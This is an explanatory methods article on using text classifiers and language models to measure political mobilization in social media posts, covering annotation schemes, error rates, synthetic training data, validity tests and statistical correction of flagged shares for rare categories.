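# Measuring political mobilization from social media posts with language models

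## What is measured when posts are read for signs of mobilization

Political mobilization is the process by which organizers, friends and events win people over to a cause and bring them to act for it. Much of it now happens in public posts on social media, where people complain about a problem, urge others to join a march, announce that they will go, or report that they went. Language models can sort millions of these posts. Social scientists use the counts to study how movements grow and fade, and governments have sought similar tools to watch protesters. In every case the models count posts, so drawing conclusions about people requires further evidence.

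### Winning agreement and bringing people to act

Collective action means effort by people, online or offline, to solve a problem they see as shared. This definition closely follows Pera and Aiello (2025), who built a classifier for Reddit comments in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* and needed a definition broad enough for online discussion. An older definition from psychology covered only efforts to improve the position of one's own group, which excludes people who campaign on behalf of others. Pera and Aiello's definition includes strikes, riots, petitions and even recycling, provided that the problem is current, has human causes, and can be acted on by people inside or outside the affected group. Researchers who study protest often use a narrower definition. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, describes challenges that people with a common purpose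 direct at elites and authorities. A comment about recycling to help the climate fits the broad definition but not the narrow one, so a chart of "collective action" may include little protest.

In 1984 Bert Klandermans, a social psychologist, split mobilization into two tasks. Consensus mobilization means convincing people of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should happen instead. Action mobilization means getting those who already agree to take part. De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020), in *Linking consensus to action*, point out that the border is partly artificial, since organizers keep arguing their case while they recruit for a march. Even so, there is a real gap between agreeing and acting. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* describes a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement by Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, in which 74 percent of the people sampled opposed the stationing of cruise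 missiles in the Netherlands and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against it. To attend, a sympathizer had to be in contact with the movement, think that going would have some effect, know others who were going, and not be ill or at work that day. Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann (2024), in *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants*, describe participation as attrition, with people dropping out at every step.

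Pera and Aiello applied this scheme to single posts. They distinguish four levels of participation: naming a problem or proposing a solution, calling on others to act, stating an intention to act, and reporting an action. The first level belongs to consensus mobilization and the other three to action mobilization. A surge of posts about a grievance is therefore evidence of agreement at most, and the Dutch figures show that agreement can lead to little protest. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) likewise observe in *The social psychology of protest* that grievances abound "while protest does not".

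### One post, its writer and a population

An analyst might use a post such as "see you all in the square on Saturday" (an invented example) to support a claim about the post itself, its author, or the public.

Even labelling the post itself takes more than its words. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2019), in *Calls to Action on Social Media*, labelled posts from the Russian protests of 2011–2013 and found that "Join us tomorrow!" could refer to a protest or a birthday party. They counted such posts as political if they could serve as political calls to action. The surrounding thread, or the group where the post appeared, will often show which meaning is intended, but the label still depends on the annotation rules. Rogers and her colleagues count an announcement of one's own plans as a call to action if the writer means to draw others along. Pera and Aiello told their annotators to choose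 the higher level where two fit, which would make the same post an intention. Neither label is wrong, but counts made under the two rules are not comparable.

Whether the writer of a post attends a protest is a separate question, and a survey provides good figures on it. De Vydt and Ketelaars questioned supporters of Hart boven Hard, a Belgian protest movement, before and after its march in Brussels in March 2016. Among the 2,646 people in the analysis, 69.6 percent of those who had said they planned to go later reported going, compared with 13 percent of those who had said "maybe" and 1.3 percent of those who had said no. A stated intention to go is thus very informative, but still wrong about three times in ten. Relying on it would also miss some participants, since about 12 percent of those who marched had answered "maybe" or "no" beforehand.

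A public post is probably weaker evidence than those survey answers. The respondents had all signed the movement's founding declaration, and they were answering researchers rather than trying to impress an audience. Somebody who writes "see you all" may be an organizer trying to make the crowd sound large, or a supporter who lives too far away to attend. Mercea and colleagues cite survey research in which posting about protests correlates strongly with joining them, but a correlation across many respondents doesn't establish what a particular writer will do. Attitudes are also hard to infer from posts. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a text mentions AI safety, which does not necessarily measure how worried its author is. To make a claim about the person, the analyst needs evidence from outside the post, such as a follow-up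 survey or a record of attendance.

If 5,000 such posts appear in a week, they may come from 5,000 people or from a few hundred who post often. It is also unclear whether reposting a call amounts to making it. Reposters can make up most of the users in a dataset. *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* (2026) applied the four levels to posts about the Los Angeles fires on the platform Bluesky. Its network held 17,119 posts and 121,175 users who had written or reposted them. Since each post has one author, at least 85 percent of those users had only reposted.

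Posts also miss people who post nothing or use another platform. Klandermans notes that even mass mobilization seldom involves more than a few percent of a population. In European surveys between 2002 and 2010, about 6 to 7 percent of respondents said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous year. Modest labelling errors can exceed a share that small, and they need not cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of social-desirability bias in language models used as annotators, found distortions in estimated shares large enough to alter a study's conclusions. A claim about the population therefore requires knowing who posts, who does not, and the classifier's error rates. Preferably, it should also draw on a crowd count made independently of the posts.

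### How a classifier sorts posts

A text classifier is a model that assigns each post to one of a fixed set of categories. It turns the post into numbers, uses them to compute a score for each category, and either picks the category with the highest score or flags the post when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more of the relevant posts but also more irrelevant ones.

To make a fine-tuned classifier, researchers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on posts that people have labelled, adjusting its parameters so that its output matches those labels as closely as possible. In zero-shot classification, researchers give a language model written instructions instead of labelled examples, and it returns a category for each post. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird movement, gave OpenAI's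 GPT-4o a detailed scheme with decision rules and ten categories, including "Call to Action", and had it answer in a fixed format.

The difference between fine-tuned and zero-shot models matters most where annotators follow an unwritten rule, because a fine-tuned model can learn the rule from the examples, while a zero-shot model has only the instructions and whatever the label's name suggests.

### Accuracy from a table of counts

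People test a classifier by labeling a sample of posts by hand and comparing its labels with theirs. In an invented example, they find 50 calls to action among 1,000 posts (a base rate of 5 percent), and a classifier sorts the same posts.

| | People: call to action | People: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 10 | 912 | 922 |
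| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category, here 40 of 78, or 0.51. Recall is the share of true calls that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of other posts that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 0.04. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.625. Accuracy is the share of all posts sorted correctly, here 95.2 percent, only slightly above the 95.0 percent that a program would get by flagging nothing.

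F1 can be calculated in several ways for the same classifier. The F1 of 0.625 is for calls to action alone, while F1 for the "something else" category is 0.97. Macro F1, which averages the categories with equal weight, is 0.80, and the average weighted by the number of posts in each category is 0.96. A reader who sees only "F1" in an abstract should therefore check which version it is.

Precision also depends on how common calls to action are among the posts. If only ten of 1,000 posts are calls to action, this classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would find eight of them and wrongly flag about 40 other posts, so five in six flags would be wrong. An accuracy figure from a sample rich in protest talk is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on an ordinary day's posts.

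Small samples also make recall hard to estimate. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, advises researchers to start with 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases from their own task. If 5 percent of posts are calls, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. If the classifier finds 12 of those, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95.

The table treats the human labels as correct, but human annotators disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rogers and colleagues reached 0.78 with three native Russian speakers labelling each post. Language models agree with one another less than one might expect. According to *The signal is the ceiling*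 (2026), Yang and colleagues compared models across fourteen published studies and found alphas between 0.16 and 0.69 for pairs of models. Swapping one model for another sometimes changed whether a study's result was statistically significant. High agreement means that the labelling rule is clear, but a clear rule may not measure mobilization. For example, annotators could agree perfectly on which posts contain the word "square".

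### From word lists to language models

The first methods used word lists. The analyst chooses terms associated with protest and counts how often they occur. This is easy to run and inspect, but it misses posts that use none of the listed terms, such as "see you all in the square on Saturday", which contains no obvious protest word. Statistical classifiers such as logistic regression improved on this by learning a weight for each word from labelled posts. BERT, released in late 2018, and the related neural networks that followed represent each word based on the words around it, so they can distinguish the month of March from a protest march.

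Rogers and colleagues got an F1 of 0.71 on their Russian posts with logistic regression and 0.78 with a Russian version of BERT, which is respectable for only 871 labelled posts. But they had chosen the posts with a list of 155 protest-related keywords and phrases, and about a third were calls to action, a far higher share than in the full stream. Pera and Aiello compared three generations of methods on one set of Reddit comments. Macro F1 for detecting any participation was 0.45 with a word list, 0.65 with a fine-tuned relative of BERT and 0.71 with a zero-shot language model.

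Labelled examples are still useful, even though current models can classify posts from instructions alone. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 test sets from recent language-processing papers and replaced each paper's own method with a current model working from a prompt alone. The prompted model matched or beat the original method on 12 of them. Where it did worse, the most common cause was an annotation convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech collection, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. The model applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Fine-tuning an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on 500 labelled examples typically closed almost all of the gap.

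Other comparisons fit this account. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models beat language models 100 to 6,000 times their size at classifying texts about armed conflict. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), zero-shot models were mostly competitive with fine-tuned models on sentiment, which needs little explaining, but most of them did worse on genre and topic, where the categories depend on specific guidelines. The label "call to action" needs more explaining than it appears to. Rogers and colleagues identified 14 core and borderline types and chose to count eight, a choice they admit has no firm theoretical basis. A prompt that does not specify which types to count leaves that choice to the model.

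Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In May 2026, Hilbig tested nine models on 34 labelling tasks from political science. The best, a commercial model, averaged an F1 of 0.668, and the best open-weight model reached 0.648 on a single laptop. Scores dropped as tasks grew more complex, from 0.70 to 0.57 on average for the commercial models, which is a reason to trust yes-or-no labels more than finer scales.

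### Who wants the measurements

Researchers want totals over time and across groups so they can test, for example, whether talk of a grievance comes before calls to act. A movement might use the same totals to see where its appeals are catching on and where it needs organizers. Rogers and colleagues propose that human rights monitors could document censorship by scanning for calls to action that later disappear. They also suggest that protesters could test wordings on a classifier to find ones that pass a censor's filter.

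Platforms might look for incitement to violence, or for posts that a government has ordered them to remove. Police might want to estimate the size of an upcoming demonstration so they can plan staffing and road closures, or they might want the organizers' names. A security service is likely to want mainly the names, and a censor would want the posts themselves, ideally before many people have seen them.

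These users can tolerate different errors. A researcher who knows the error rates in the table above can correct the total from 78 calls to about 50 and publish the corrected figure. An officer who uses the same 78 posts to look for agitators will investigate someone who did not call for anything in 38 cases.

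## Choosing categories, labelling posts and training the classifier

The number of wrong flags depends largely on choices researchers make before running a classifier on new posts: what the categories include, which posts people label, and which examples the model learns from. Pera and Aiello described their Reddit classifier in enough detail for a reader to follow each choice. Other teams have since reused the classifier. *Twitter climate discourse as a signal of pro-environmental behaviors* (2026), for instance, applies it to tweets and compares the results with survey data.

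### What counts as participation

Pera and Aiello's definition requires a current, human-made problem that people inside or outside the affected group can act on. The problem may affect just one person if that person's case is typical of something wider, and it may lie in the past if it still does damage. A comment expresses participation if it fits one of the four levels.

Because the definition isn't tied to a particular cause, one classifier can be used for both climate campaigns and strikes. The drawback is that a lot of ordinary political talk also qualifies, mostly at the lowest level, "problem-solution", which includes any comment that identifies an issue, assigns blame or proposes a remedy. When the two authors labelled comments themselves, they disagreed mainly about whether a comment belonged at this level or at none. Disagreements concentrated at one boundary mean that the definition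 leaves that boundary unclear, and adding annotators will not fix this.

The lowest level, problem-solution, also combines complaints with proposals. Moldovan, Pera and colleagues (2025), in *Podcasts as a Medium for Participation in Collective Action*, ran the classifiers on podcasts about racial justice from May and June 2020, around the murder of George Floyd, and looked for emotions in the same sentences. Intentions were associated with optimism and reported actions with joy, but problem-solution sentences were not associated with any particular emotion. The researchers suspect that angry complaints and hopeful proposals cancel out. That is only a guess, since the classifier gave the right level to just 23 percent of the sentences they checked. Splitting the level would separate complaints from proposals, but it would require more labelling and is unnecessary for some questions. *Framing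 Unionization on Facebook* (2025), a study of posts before union elections in the United States, coded diagnosis and remedy separately, and merging them barely changed which features of the posts predicted the result.

Recording only the highest level loses information when a comment contains a complaint, a call for others to act and a plan. Pera and Aiello acknowledge that annotators could have ticked several levels instead. Ticking several levels takes longer, but it lets later researchers recount the posts under a different rule.

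Narrower schemes are easier to apply. Siskou, Giralt Mirón and colleagues (2022), in *Automatized Detection and Annotation for Calls to Action in Latin-American Social Media*, looked only for calls to vote and left out calls to attend demonstrations, because the political scientists they worked with were studying voters. Hand-written rules, such as searching for imperatives of "vote" and for the election date, reached an F1 of 0.85 on 1,000 posts. That figure should be treated with some caution because the reported overall precision (0.95) is higher than the precision on either platform (0.92 and 0.81), which is impossible if all three describe the same posts. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* sorts posts by what they do in a conversation, with categories such as condemnation, personal testimony and humour, but none for intentions or completed actions. Its scheme would suit a study of protest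 rhetoric, but a researcher studying how people move from complaint to action needs something like the four levels.

### Finding posts worth labelling

A random sample of Reddit would contain very little mobilization, so Pera and Aiello searched the titles and descriptions of the 40,000 communities with the most subscribers for "activism", "activist" and "rights". This produced 73 communities. After reading through them, they kept 42, which contained 120 million comments up to December 2023. They dropped communities about copyright and games, for example, but also some about the rights of tenants and the unemployed, which another researcher might have kept.

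The three words suit some movements better than others. The list includes r/MensRights, r/WhiteRights and r/LockdownSkepticism, so it is not uniformly left-wing, but it has r/prochoice and no community opposed to abortion. The authors warn that the choice may tilt the data to the left. A classifier trained on such a list may recognize a call to action more readily when it uses left-wing vocabulary, which would bias any later comparison of left and right.

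The second step kept only comments with at least two matches to a dictionary of 47 terms that psychologists had associated with collective action. It then cut each comment down to the sentence with the most matches and the sentences on either side. Both the training and test comments passed through this filter, so every reported score is for text that already contains the vocabulary of activism. A post like "see you all in the square on Saturday" probably never reached an annotator, and the scores don't show whether the classifier would catch it.

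Labelling a random sample instead captures relevant posts that a filter would miss, but if one post in a hundred is a call to action, finding 100 calls takes about 10,000 labels. A reasonable compromise is to train on filtered posts and test on unfiltered ones. If money is short, labelling a few hundred posts that the filter rejected will at least show roughly how many relevant posts it misses. If many of them are relevant, the filter is too strict.

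### From 2,100 comments to 369

For the training labels, Pera and Aiello drew 50 comments from each of the 42 communities and put all 2,100 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for a fee. Workers earned 18 cents a label, or $7.20 an hour at 90 seconds each. Pera and Aiello mixed in control comments with known answers and discarded all labels from workers who got more than half of these wrong. They then dropped comments with fewer than two remaining annotators or no clear majority. Only 369 comments remained, fewer than one in five: 202 at the problem-solution level, 44 calls to action, 14 intentions, 9 reported actions and 100 with no participation.

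The control comments all belonged to one of the four levels of participation and never to "none", so a worker who saw participation everywhere could pass. Among the labels left after the clean-up, 73 percent are participation, compared with 26 percent in the test set, which the authors drew from the same communities through the same filter and labelled themselves. That difference is too large to be chance. Either the workers labelled too many comments as participation or the clean-up removed mostly "none" comments, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Because of this skew, a model trained on these 369 comments alone caught 96 percent of the participation in the test set, but 71 percent of the comments it flagged were not participation.

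Agreement among the crowdworkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86, but this was calculated after a clean-up that removed the workers and comments that caused disagreement. Such a clean-up raises agreement without making anyone more reliable. If two people label 100 comments, disagree on 20 and delete those 20, their remaining labels agree perfectly. The two authors reached only 0.69 when they labelled 80 test comments with a detailed codebook, but nobody had screened those comments for agreement. The two figures are also hard to compare because the categories occur in different proportions in the two sets, which changes the agreement expected by chance. The 0.69 is the better guide to how clear the categories are, though it may still be too high, since the two authors had designed the scheme. The first author then labelled the other 729 test comments alone.

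Agreement is even lower on harder material. In Moldovan and colleagues' study, three of the researchers labelled podcast sentences, and their agreement was 0.32 on whether a sentence expressed participation and 0.40 on the level of participation.

A few trained annotators can work from a codebook that is too long for crowdworkers, which is why the test set was labelled this way. Trained annotators are slower and cost more per label, but crowdsourcing saves little if a project discards four labels in five. Whoever does the labelling, researchers should calculate agreement before removing any data and report how much they removed.

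### Synthetic examples for the rare levels

Fourteen intentions and nine reported actions are far too few to train on, so Pera and Aiello had Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, write new comments. For each real comment in every class except the largest, the model wrote 20 variants with the same structure and intent but a slightly different topic. Pera and Aiello checked these variants by hand. The added comments raised the number of intentions from 14 to 275.

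About 95 percent of the training examples for intention are synthetic, and all of them derive from 14 comments. If those comments were all worded like "I'm planning to go", the model has learned hundreds of variations of that sentence but very little about other ways to express intention, such as "see you there".

The synthetic examples raised macro F1 for detecting any participation from 0.36 to 0.65 with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The test set held only human-written comments, so the gain applies to human-written text. An alternative that trained on real comments did worse. It copied each label to the most similar comments in the same Reddit thread, assuming they belonged to the same class. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on the result identified no intentions or reported actions correctly. Perhaps replies to a comment such as "I'll be there" resemble it in wording without stating an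 intention to take part.

Where a team can get more real examples, they are better than synthetic ones. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning entry in a German contest that included calls to action. The researchers had 1,434 human-labelled calls and added no synthetic ones. For rarer classes, such as tweets glorifying violence, they used GPT-5.4 to write examples, but capped these at three quarters of any class and kept them out of the test data. They did not measure whether the additions helped. A team that uses synthetic posts should train the classifier once with them and once without, then compare both versions on human-written posts. If adding synthetic posts improves the score only on other synthetic posts, the model has learned the generator's style.

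### How well the classifiers did

Pera and Aiello sort comments in two stages. One model detects whether a comment expresses participation, and a second assigns a level to those that do. This suits researchers who only need to detect participation, but the second model cannot recover a comment that the first one misses.

In the first stage, zero-shot Llama 3 8B had a macro F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for RoBERTa. The 0.71 given for RoBERTa in the paper's abstract is the average F1 weighted by class size, on which Llama 3 scored 0.77. For the participation class, RoBERTa's precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.60, so more than half of its flags were wrong and it missed two in five participation comments. It flagged about 35 percent of the test comments, while the true share was 26 percent.

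The researchers chose RoBERTa anyway, mainly for speed. It took 0.007 seconds per comment on their hardware, compared with 0.67 seconds for the zero-shot model. Processing the 120 million comments in the 42 communities would take about ten days with RoBERTa and two and a half years with the zero-shot model. Speed matters much less for a smaller collection, and a team with 50,000 posts could use the more accurate model.

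Some classes in the second stage have few examples. The table gives the number of examples for each class and the F1 scores of the two main models, both trained with synthetic examples.

| Class | Crowd-labelled comments | With synthetic examples | Test comments | F1, RoBERTa | F1, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solution | 202 | 202 | 146 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Call to action | 44 | 234 | 39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
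| Intention | 14 | 275 | 11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Reported action | 9 | 182 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| None | 100 | 240 | 600 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Macro F1 | | | | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Calls to action score highest, perhaps because they so often contain an imperative. The problem-solution level scores poorly despite having the most real examples, which suggests a problem with its definition. For intention, the precision and recall behind the F1 of 0.29 imply that the classifier flagged 17 comments and found 4 of the 11 true cases. Finding one more would have raised F1 to about 0.34. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. The combination that scored 0.52 was picked as the best of 61 combinations of model and training data using the test comments themselves, so luck may account for part of its lead. These figures are too weak to support a chart of intentions over time.

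The wording of the prompt mattered too. The zero-shot model was tested with and without the paper's definition of a collective action problem. In the first stage the definition made almost no difference (0.71 against 0.70), but in the second it cut F1 for calls to action from 0.54 to 0.39. With the definition, the model was much stricter about which posts it labelled as calls. Precision rose from 0.61 to 0.83, which would look like an improvement on its own, but recall fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

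A prompt can also differ from the rules the annotators followed. In one study, researchers had Llama 3 rewrite their label definitions to suit a language model. The original definition accepts a comment that does any one of three things: name a problem, assign blame or propose a solution. The yes-or-no prompt is narrower, describing a comment that "highlights an issue and suggests a way to fix it". *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested this kind of substitution on news coverage. The same model produced different labels when it used a codebook written by people and one of similar meaning that it had written itself.

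Errors of this sort can't be detected without hand-labelled posts. *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* applied the four levels zero-shot and classed 62 percent of local users' participation posts as reported action, whereas the share in the Reddit test set was 6 percent. People near a fire may well have had more action to report, since many would have been donating or volunteering, but the model may also have applied the label too freely. The study gives no accuracy figures that would help decide between these explanations.

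### Newer models on similar tasks

Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, so its scores don't show the limit of zero-shot classification. But tests from 2026 give little reason to expect a newer model alone to solve the problem. Steigerwald and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning for five open-weight models, the largest with 128 billion parameters, and fine-tuning gave better results for all five. On calls to action, the largest model scored 7 points of macro F1 higher with fine-tuning, even though the researchers had used an automatic search to find a good prompt. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), small fine-tuned models also outperformed every zero-shot set-up on Reddit comments responding to misinformation, most clearly at recognizing comments whose writers believed the false claim.

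Newer models are not always better, either. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on posts about disasters, and GPT-4o did consistently better than the later GPT-5.1. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better. Anyone planning to use the four levels could run a new model over the 809 Reddit test comments in minutes, and it would be worth doing so before relying on the 2024 scores.

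The German contest also shows how well classifiers can perform with good data. The winning system combined the votes of nine fine-tuned models and reached a macro F1 of 0.896 on calls to action. If calls are as common in the test tweets as in the training data (9 percent), that implies an F1 of about 0.81 for the calls themselves, well above the 0.64 on Reddit. But the tasks differ, because the German annotators judged only whether a tweet urges readers to take a specific action, and all the tweets came from the network of one right-wing extremist group. *abullardUR@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (Bullard, 2025) dates the tweets in the previous year's contest to 2014–2016. Steigerwald and colleagues say their system needs fresh validation before anyone uses it on another platform or in another language.

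### Four tests of validity

F1 measures agreement with the annotators, not construct validity, which is whether the labels capture the concept they are named after. Pera and Aiello ran four tests of construct validity, all on the yes-or-no RoBERTa classifier.

The researchers first tested whether the classifier was simply detecting political topics. They took three Reddit threads, on Covid vaccination, a lawsuit against the trading app Robinhood, and voting, and used a separate program to group the comments by topic. The classifier flagged comments in every thread, and the flagged comments did not correspond to the topic groups. Next, the researchers ran the classifier on news sentences that others had labelled for agreement or disagreement that global warming is a serious concern. It flagged some sentences of every stance, which suggests that it measures something other than opinion.

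Both tests are useful for ruling out a specific confusion, but a classifier that flagged comments at random would also pass them, since its flags would be spread over all topics and stances too. Showing that the flags were correct would have required labelling those comments by hand.

In the third test, the 47 filter terms were deleted from the test comments or replaced with random words. The share of comments flagged did not change significantly, so the classifier is evidently doing more than counting those words. However, the share could also stay stable if about as many comments gained a flag as lost one. The test is also only a partial substitute for testing on posts that never passed the filter, because the edited comments were originally written with activist vocabulary.

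Finally, they applied the classifier to 1,000 passages from debates in the British parliament and inspected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring passages. The published examples contrast speeches about aid for Gaza with procedural remarks. Even a mediocre classifier should get these extremes right. They did not examine passages near the threshold, where most errors occur.

Communities with more female, older and left-leaning users had larger shares of participation comments. Two of these patterns were expected from earlier research, and the paper explains the third, the one for age, by noting that "older" is relative on a site where most users are young. But the result may not be a sound test of theory, because the training communities may lean left, which could make the classifier better at recognizing left-wing participation.

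The podcast study is a harder test, because the researchers labelled new material by hand. The yes-or-no classifier held up fairly well on speech, with a macro F1 of 0.60, but the level classifier's score fell from 0.52 to 0.22. This is a clear case of domain shift, in which a classifier loses accuracy on text unlike its training data. Nobody could have predicted this difference between the two classifiers from their Reddit scores.

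Every test compares text with text, so none of this work measures whether anyone acted offline. A comment such as "I marched yesterday" belongs in the highest level whether or not the writer marched.

### When a language model does the labelling

Many researchers now have a language model label the posts directly instead of training a classifier. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers with 50 measurements made by prompting a model. In 29 of the 50, the researchers referred to the concept with only a word or short phrase, which left its definition to the model. Eight measurements had no validation. Most of the rest relied on a single kind of evidence, usually agreement with human labels or another program. In one case, the labelled sample was 50 posts out of 68,000.

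A model that gives the same answer on repeated runs may still not measure what it is meant to measure. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* used 348 submissions to a European Union consultation on regulating AI, from respondents who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model scored the texts five times, with nearly identical results, but its scores correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 to 0.18. Part of the gap is not model error, since an organization may stress a risk in a public letter for tactical reasons. Similarly, a model may consistently and accurately measure how militant people sound in protest posts but be a poor measure of how committed they are.

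Researchers may be tempted to explain away poor agreement between a model's labels and human ones. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to code posts about political violence in France and the United States, then compared its labels with manual coding for 100 posts from each country. Chance-corrected agreement on how a post framed the events was 0.45 for the French posts and 0.39 for the American ones, where 1 is perfect. The human coder tended to focus on the violent act and the model on its political implications. The paper interprets this difference as consistent with its theory that framing depends on the observer. A simpler explanation is that the coder and the model were applying different definitions, in which case the codebook needed rewriting.

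### LLM hacking

Labelling errors matter most when they change a conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether calls to action became more common after a movement's leaders were arrested. If the model misses the same share of calls before and after the arrests, the comparison is weaker but still shows the right direction of change. If people turn to irony and hints after the arrests, and the model misses more of these less direct calls, the results may show a fall that never happened. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the general point that error rates have to be equal across the groups being compared, which helps explain why switching models can change a study's result.

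Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, and tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B". For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on a model's labels, then checked whether the two led to the same conclusion. The model's labels could show a difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference found in the human labels, or reverse its direction.

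Their summary figure averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where there is no real difference and one for hypotheses where there is. It was 31 percent for the best models and about 50 percent for the smallest, compared with about 62 percent for random conclusions. It ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing, which are closer to the judgements involved in mobilization. Even when a model got the direction of a difference right, its estimate of the size was off by 41 percent or more on average.

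The study uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, accidentally or deliberately, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. By picking among the models and prompts tested, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68 percent of cases. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. These findings are compatible because no style of prompt is reliably safer, but results still vary enough from prompt to prompt for a researcher to pick one that gives the result they want.

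The 31 percent may be somewhat too high. The reference is itself a significance test on a limited sample, and when its result is close to the usual threshold, a few changed labels will flip it, whoever assigned them. Error rates near the threshold approached 70 percent. The models tested date from the period of Llama 3 and GPT-4o. But Baumann and colleagues removed every text on which the human annotators disagreed, which a real study of mobilization cannot do, so the figure could also be too low for such a study.

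Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers pooled human and model labels without correction. But if 5 percent of posts are calls to action, a sample of 100 contains only about five, too few to detect anything but a very large change. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label reduce false positives but miss more real differences.

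The most useful precaution in the arrests example is to hand-label one random sample of posts from before the arrests and another from after, and to compare the model's error rates on the two. If the rates differ noticeably, the trend is suspect whatever the overall F1. The researcher should also fix the model and the prompt before looking at any results and report every combination tried, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. Keeping the exact model also matters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change hosted models without notice, and the disaster study could not exactly reproduce an earlier GPT-4 result because OpenAI had withdrawn access to that version. With an open-weight model, a researcher can store the file and rerun the labels years later. The guide also notes that labelling everything by hand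 can still be cheaper for small projects.

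## Turning classified posts into figures for a population or a person

The share of posts that a classifier flags rarely equals the share that belongs to the category. Pera and Aiello's RoBERTa classifier flagged 35.5 percent of their Reddit test comments as expressing participation, but only 25.8 percent of the test comments did. Someone who knows the classifier's error rates can calculate the true share from the flagged one. This correction works well for common categories but badly for rare ones, and calls to protest are very rare on most platforms.

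### Correcting the flagged share

Some flags fall on posts that belong to the category and others on posts that do not, so

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

RoBERTa had a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.27. On the test set, correct flags made up 0.60 × 25.8 = 15.5 percent of all comments and wrong flags 0.27 × 74.2 = 20.0 percent, which together give 35.5 percent. Solving the equation for the true share gives

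true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

or (0.355 − 0.27) ÷ (0.60 − 0.27) = 0.258. It has to come out right here, because the error rates were calculated from the same comments. The formula is useful for posts that nobody has labelled, but only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on them.

Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen. The divisor, recall minus false positive rate, reflects how well the classifier separates the two kinds of post. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the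 correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. RoBERTa's divisor is 0.33, so an error of one point in the false positive rate can shift the corrected share by as much as three points.

### Rare categories

The test comments came from activist communities and had passed a keyword filter, so about a quarter of them expressed participation. The share would be much lower among all posts on a platform. The table shows how RoBERTa's flags change as the true share falls. The last column shows a hypothetical, much better classifier, with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

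| True share | Share RoBERTa flags | RoBERTa flags that are right | Better classifier's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8% | 35.5% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 28.7% | 10% | 98% |
| 2% | 27.7% | 4% | 95% |
| 1% | 27.3% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.005% | 27.0% | 0.01% | 4% |

At a true share of 1 percent, nearly every post RoBERTa flags is a false positive, and the share it flags barely changes when participation does. If participation doubled to 2 percent, the flagged share would rise by a third of a percentage point. If participation stayed at 1 percent but the false positive rate drifted from 27 to 28 percent, perhaps because an election had more people arguing about politics, the flagged share would rise by a full point. A researcher still using the old rate would then calculate a true share of 4 percent and report a three-point rise, although participation had not changed.

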